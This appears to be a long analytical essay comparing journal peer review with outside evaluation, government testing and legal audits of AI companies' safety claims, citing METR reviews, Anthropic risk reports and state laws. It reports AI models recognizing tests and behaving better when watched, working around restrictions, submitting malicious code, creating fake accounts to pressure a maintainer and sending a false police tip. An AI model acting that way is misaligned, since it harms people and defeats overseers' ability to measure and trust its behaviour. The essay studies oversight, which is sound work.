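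Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented example of such a panel's review, which concerns a model that stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported" but lists three gaps. First, the AI model that graded the answers disagreed with human graders about 8 percent of the time, which would mean about 190 misjudged answers, and the claim did not account for this. Second, nobody had tested the model with software that lets it act as an agent. Third, nobody had checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested. The example also describes training that "reduces" a refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent, an error similar to one in DeepSeek's supplement.

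The panel could not decide what "meaningful" should mean. A rise in the success rate from one to two in 10,000 would be too small for any study to detect but might matter a great deal if each success could kill thousands of people. Whether such a rise is meaningful is a question of inductive risk, and expertise in statistics or virology does not entitle a referee to answer it for the public.

### What three model reports left out

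STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, is a more modest remedy. It is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its items include an example question, the exact model version, the number of runs, the scores of human experts and the time the company allowed for interpreting the results before release. The time is included because several teams often do the testing under intense time pressure. Under STREAM, a company should give any detail that is too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body.

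STREAM covers only the reporting. A company could do well on it by describing a poor test clearly, but readers could then see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three reports from that spring with the checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Each report alone did much less well. On its best-documented test, OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

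Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer from a list. This suggested that o3 was no more capable in that field. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

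In its chart, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Showing that a model scores below experts is a natural way to rule out a danger, but readers of the original chart could not have known that this argument no longer worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

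None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion about the danger. In 1989 physicists had such a condition for cold fusion, the absence of the neutrons that fusion should have produced. If a company doesn't state in advance which results would count against its conclusion, it can read almost any set of scores as reassuring. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish an indicative list of such results, which they could revise later with an explanation.

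The three people who assessed the companies' reports had also helped write the checklist, so they were measuring companies against their own idea of a good report. They reduced this problem by having two people score most of the tests independently and by sending the results to the companies for objections. Their sample is now more than a year old, and they thought that reports were becoming more detailed. None of their criteria required publication in a journal, and a company could meet most of them by adding a few pages to its next system card.

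### Tests that a model recognizes

Even if a company publishes everything and three other laboratories repeat its safety test and get the same score, that score may not show how the model behaves in real use. Such agreement would be excellent evidence in most sciences, where the thing measured does not react to being tested. A palladium rod, for example, gives off the same heat whether or not anybody is measuring it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The press release for their report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can behave differently when they detect a test.

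Imagine a model that misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate will be

0.1 × 2% = 0.2%,

a tenth of the true figure. Every laboratory that repeats the test will also get about 0.2 percent. Replication exposes chance and careless work, but an error that is built into the test will recur each time. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar effect on emissions testers, who could have repeated the official test all day and got the same clean result. Volkswagen's engineers intended that, whereas a model may learn to recognize tests without anybody meaning to teach it.

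In a UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they did less harm but remarked more often that they were being tested, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The newer models may be safer, better at recognizing a test, or both, and the reduction in harm alone isn't enough to tell which.

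A model's test score can also vary for reasons unrelated to recognition. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Even a repeatable multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor guide to how safely a model behaves when it writes emails and runs programs.

One promising remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a company takes conversations that people had with earlier models, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply, which auditors then check. Such a test should be harder for a model to recognize, and the company doesn't have to think of every possible failure beforehand. The method works less well when a model uses tools,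 because the testers may have to rebuild the websites and files it was working with. It also depends on private conversations, which companies hold but journals don't. Outsiders could try something similar with public collections of chats, though the researchers want newer and more representative ones.

### Bad news from the developer

The University of Utah could gain only from a good result. A patent on a cell that produced no heat would have been worthless, and Congress would not have considered paying for an institute to study one. AI companies have the same motive to announce good results, but they also publish findings that make them look bad.

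Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data. These disclosures would not attract customers, but the report also shows how much a developer still controls when it discloses its own failures. Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also made a safety claim by judging for itself that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia Police Department then disclosed that it was one of the organizations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Fortune's *Anthropic's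 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates that incident to 18 July, twelve weeks before Anthropic's report.

Such disclosures are not entirely voluntary either. Anthropic had to notify the agencies, any of which might have gone public, and a company that expects an incident to become public has good reason to disclose it first. Stan reports that US officials then said AI companies must notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. The British institute published its own account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an earlier disclosure, in July, which came after a similar one by OpenAI.

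Events after Anthropic's July disclosure suggest that sharing records with outsiders can help a developer find what it missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. It had used a quick search because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon, and the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling records to share with the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

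A referee reading the July announcement could not have known about the missing transcripts. The missing transcripts came to light because the records had to be handed to METR, and this happened before METR had read them. For bad news, a quick, incomplete report that is later corrected is often better than a complete report that comes late. Sending the announcement to a journal first would probably have done harm, because other developers would have waited months to learn that they should check whether their own test systems were connected to the internet.

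### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think AI developers benefit commercially from warning that their models are dangerous. Uljan Sharka, the head of the European AI company Domyn, told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that talk of danger props up OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations before they sell shares to the public, and that AI technology has reached a plateau. Sharka sells a competing product, so he has his own interest in saying this. His claim about the plateau soon looked wrong, since OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts eight days later. But he could still be right about the motive, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful.

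OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears are real and come from private tests of models that Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but outsiders would have to accept evidence they can't examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a standard for reassuring claims that would put such evidence in the restricted tier until someone independent has seen it, and it would be odd to hold warnings to a lower standard.

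How much a reader should believe a company's safety claim depends partly on how likely the company would be to publish it if it were false. Suppose a company would issue a dramatic warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so a reader who began at even odds should become only 60 percent confident that it is. Hardly any company would invent an embarrassing admission, so suppose the probabilities for one are 0.5 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The same reader should then become 98 percent confident that it is true. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why Anthropic's account of its models misusing web forms deserves more belief than a general statement that AI is dangerous. Readers should also infer little from silence, since in this example the company leaves half of its real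 embarrassments unpublished.

Many warnings fall between these extremes. In July 2026 Anthropic published research in which Claude, playing an assistant at a fictional version of the company, helped an employee leak evidence of a safety problem after the chief executive decided to go ahead with a release. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*'This is AI out of control'*, 2026) that "Anthropic seems to have an incentive to say LLMs are very dangerous", and that researchers can arrange such scenarios to get a particular outcome. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, replied that the model had no instructions to leak anything and that nobody could say who was accountable.

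Because the researchers had told the model to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", the experiment can't show how often Claude would do this in an ordinary office. It can show that Claude is capable of it, which takes only one good example. In this respect a warning is more like the Utah claim than a reassurance is, because it reports an event that others can try to reproduce. Outsiders could also read the transcripts. The Bureau's reporter did, and found that the overruled executive was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which the company's 14,000-word post didn't mention.

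The harm from misjudging a safety warning depends on what people do in response. If a company exaggerates its model's hacking ability and the owners of important software believe it, they spend some money fixing flaws that they ought to have fixed anyway. If the warning is true and they dismiss it as marketing, criminals may find the flaws first. The owners would therefore be foolish to wait for peer review. A false warning that leads a government to restrict open-weight models could do much more harm, and the restrictions would partly benefit the companies that issued the warning. A government should insist on seeing the private tests before acting on that kind of warning.

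## Outside assessors in place of referees

A government that sees a company's private tests still needs experts who can judge them. A journal editor chooses such experts, passes on their questions and holds the paper until the authors have answered. Somebody would have to do the same for a safety claim. The candidates include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, firms that AI companies hire, government institutes and, from 2028, the auditors that an Illinois law will require.

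Five tests help to compare them:

1. *Independence*: can the assessor give an unwelcome answer without losing money, friends or future access?
2. *Expertise*: does the assessor understand both the models and the danger in question?
3. *Access to evidence*: can the assessor see the model, the logs and the internal records, or only what the company has written?
4. *Power*: can the assessor delay the claim or get it changed?
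5. *Published record*: can the public read what the assessor examined, what it concluded and what it had to leave out?

The energy department's cold fusion panel would have passed most of these tests. Its members were independent of the University of Utah, knew both electrochemistry and nuclear physics, visited the laboratories and published their reasons. They had no power over the claim, which had been public for more than seven months when they reported, but their advice affected who got research money.

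### METR's review of the August risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. It had no plans to release one of them, Model 2, so customers could not test it. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

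Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this part of the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm that other kinds of misalignment might cause. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which adds little independent scrutiny.

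Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all at METR, reviewed the same argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

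METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

The reason for agreeing matters because a model's abilities change faster than anything else in the argument. As a rough simplification, a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is able to cause one, a model that is misaligned, and safeguards that fail:

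risk = P(able) × P(misaligned) × P(safeguards fail).

Two assessors can reach the same answer from different numbers. These are invented:

| | Assessor who trusts the alignment training | Assessor who trusts the model's limits |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| The model is misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 10% |
| Risk today | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
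| Risk once a model is certainly able | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Both assessors would sign a statement that today's risk is low. But the one who relies on the model's limits expects the risk to rise a hundredfold as models improve, while the other expects it to rise tenfold. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference, and would probably assume the verdict stays valid for longer than it does.

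### How it compares with a referee's report

METR found the report's conclusion plausible but thought the argument did not support it well enough. A journal referee with that opinion would probably have recommended major revisions, and the editor could have held the paper until Anthropic either found better evidence of alignment or openly based its case on the models' limits. No editor had that power over Anthropic's report, which had been public for 67 days when METR's review appeared, and Anthropic was not obliged to change it.

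Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this, and added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its comments had led to minor changes but had not altered any conclusion. In that respect, readers learned more about the review than they do from most journals, which usually keep referees' names and reports confidential.

An unused veto can still affect how much an approving review is worth. Suppose an evaluator approves 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. A reader who begins at even odds and sees one approval should become 80 percent confident that the model is safe. Now suppose that the company quietly engages three such evaluators, who err independently, and vetoes every unfavorable review. At least one would approve a dangerous model with probability

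1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

and a safe one about 99 percent of the time, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 67 percent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and it let METR publish criticism that it could have suppressed. But the reader can't check. A company could remove the doubt by announcing each review when it begins, as medical researchers register their trials.

METR's earlier reviews were more like ordinary refereeing, because Anthropic revised its reports. In March METR (2026) published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. The review had headings familiar to referees, covering the adequacy of the information, the rigor of the analysis and points of disagreement. METR had also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

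METR's main disagreement in March was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which it thought the model might have recognized as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A review before the release could not have used that evidence, so a company can't count on the same reassurance when deciding whether a model is safe to launch.

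METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to its February argument about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. It advised Anthropic to survey more of its staff about their use of the models and to give them a finer choice of answers, which an editor could have made a condition of publication.

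The timing used to be better. The company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that October together with an internal review and one by METR, so readers could see the objections on the same day as the claim.

### More access and fewer published details

What an evaluator can learn depends heavily on its arrangement with the developer. Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest programming tasks, using the same kind of connection that software developers use. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR therefore could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a near-perfect score on a test doesn't show how far someone's ability exceeds what the test covers. Based on other evidence, including a small amount from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos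 5 probably still could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR had far better access for two documents it published on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff read the private version of the August risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

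The private version also showed that the public statement, though true, left out useful information. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A referee with only the public text would have had no reason to object, because 1.97 is less than 2.

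The public can't retrace most of METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

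This is much better than cutting the evidence silently, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question where judgments differ. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. In October METR had read one document and published its whole review. In November it saw much more material, which made its opinion more valuable, but the opinion was also harder to check because METR could show much less.

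### Who decides what evaluators publish

Contracts have not matched AI developers' public promises about evaluators' freedom. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not edit the main conclusions outside reviewers wanted to make public, and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the negotiations, that until at least 5 October both companies had wanted strict control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report and the companies' replies.

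Both companies were worried about trade secrets, especially if reviewers worked inside one company and later went to a rival. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its arrangements. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and reviewers could say when the cuts were large.

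These are real concerns, and the sources' account was already partly out of date when Reuters published it, since one source said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had moved on by 8 October. But the companies also considered forbidding reviewers to work at two AI companies at once, which would make evaluators less independent. An evaluator with four clients can risk annoying one of them, but an evaluator with a single client may have to close if that client leaves. A ban on passing information between clients, with penalties, would protect the same secrets with less harm to evaluators' independence.

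Anthropic soon offered METR better terms. From 15 October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, and it gave up any veto over their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR's November documents show that the company could still redact non-public information, so it could remove much of the support for a review even though it could no longer stop one.

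OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. But the company's pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Can an evaluator be independent of its subject?

Amodei compared his plan for embedded evaluators to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A bank can't dismiss those supervisors, however. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

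METR itself supplied some of the evidence for this when it disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

The objection about authority seems right. The objection about friendship is harder to assess. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's arguments in public, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do, but it agreed with the company's overall verdict in its March, October and November reviews. It may have agreed because the risk really was low, or because it was reluctant to accuse its friends of endangering the world. These explanations will be hard to tell apart until METR reviews a case in which the evidence is bad.

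Payment raises a similar problem. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so payment need not ruin an audit. But American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, and a separate board inspects the accountants' work. AI evaluators do not yet face equivalent rotation rules or inspections.

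A government tester doesn't need the company's money. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of the incident without waiting for Anthropic's. No other assessor discussed here has published such embarrassing news about a model before its developer did.

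The institute had a stake in this case, though, because it was investigating harm from its own test. It has since stopped allowing internet access as a standard part of such tests. Governments may also want their national AI industry to succeed, or want to stay on good terms with companies that let them see models early. It is valuable that government testers aren't paid by the company, but they may still have other reasons to go easy on it.

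### Auditing before there are standards

Expertise is a problem for all of these bodies. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with evaluators. AI evaluators often have to invent the rules while applying them, whereas accountants can check a company's books against an agreed set.

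Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model was trained to do well on it. If the methods are this immature, an auditor's certificate only adds another opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and eventually develop proper standards.

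In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and many colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that outside auditors with secure access to non-public information check an AI company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Publication alone can't settle whether the claims are true, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security and management, because a model that passes its tests can still do harm if somebody steals it or staff ignore a warning.

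Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. At level 2, they see more of the company's internal information and depend less on what it tells them. Brundage and colleagues propose this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 reduce the need for trust further. Level 4 is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and it is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

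The grades would show readers how much an assessor had seen, which the word "independent" does not. METR's October review, which relied on a single document from the company, would belong near the bottom of the scale. Its November assessment looks closer to level 2. Newspapers can describe both as independent reviews by METR, even though the November team had seen much more.

Cotra's objection still applies, because access can't replace a missing method, but it applies to some claims much more than to others. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its filters against biological weapons turned off. Whether a filter was on, how many times a company ran a test, and which model earned a score are all questions of fact, and an auditor with the logs can answer them in private as well as the public could. But experts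 who see the same evidence disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, so readers need to see that evidence too, or at least enough of it to understand the disagreement. Auditors could start on the factual questions now, before there is a science of alignment.

### What the law requires

Most existing rules require companies to disclose information but do not require outsiders to check it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the American state laws.

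| Measure | When it applies | What companies must do | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Disclosure of any outside evaluators' role, but no required audit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | Signatories assess serious risks and send reports to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
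| White House commitments | Auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Yes, but voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Obligations similar to California's | Annual independent audits |

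California's law does more to keep safety claims accurate than the table suggests, because it also forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can fine a developer for such a statement, whereas a journal cannot fine an author. But the state would have to prove that the statement was misleading, and without an audit it might not know which statements to investigate. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

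The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators. Under the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model, ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses, which is more power than any journal editor has.

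Oddly, the White House commitments have the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) hiring their auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due. The auditors can use that month to learn how the companies work. But until the standards exist, an auditor who approves a company's controls can only be saying that they seem reasonable, which is Cotra's complaint.

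### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Journal refereeing | Evaluation under a company contract | Government testing | Audit required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good, though referees may be competitors | Weak, because the company chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement | Good toward the company, less certain toward the government's own interests | Fair to good, depending on who appoints and pays the auditor |
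| Expertise | Good on methods, uneven on particular errors | Good, but in short supply | Good at the British institute, uneven elsewhere | Unknown, since the first audits under Illinois law come in 2028 |
| Access to evidence | Poor, usually just the manuscript | Anything from a paying customer's access to nearly an employee's | Often early access to models, usually by agreement | Potentially the best, if the law compels disclosure |
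| Power | Can refuse the paper but not stop the release | Persuasion | Advice in Britain, possible restriction or withdrawal in the EU | Depends on the law, and an annual audit will usually follow the release |
| Published record | The paper, but seldom the referees' reports | Sometimes a full review, often with redactions | At the government's discretion | Depends on the law |

Referees have the least access and the least power over the release, which matter most for a claim that a model is safe. Premise 4 is therefore mostly wrong about safety claims. Referees can improve a system card or a test method, but they can't see what METR saw in the private risk report, and they often have only a few hours for a review.

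Evaluation under contract has so far produced the most useful examinations, but it is also the easiest for a company to weaken. A law could remove several of the weaknesses without creating a new body of experts. It could let a regulator choose the evaluator from an approved list, with companies paying into a common fund, and forbid companies to dismiss an evaluator without giving a public reason. It could also require evaluators to state in every review what they asked to see but did not get. METR could repeat its November assessment under those rules with the same staff, and Anthropic would lose only its choice of reviewer and its ability to end the arrangement quietly.

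An annual audit would still be too slow for individual models. With releases as frequent as Anthropic's, a yearly auditor would examine some models only after customers had moved on to the next. The auditor would do better to examine what stays the same between releases, such as monitoring, record-keeping and the tests. Evaluators with permanent access could then check each new model before its launch, and they would need the right to publish an objection the day the company announces the model.
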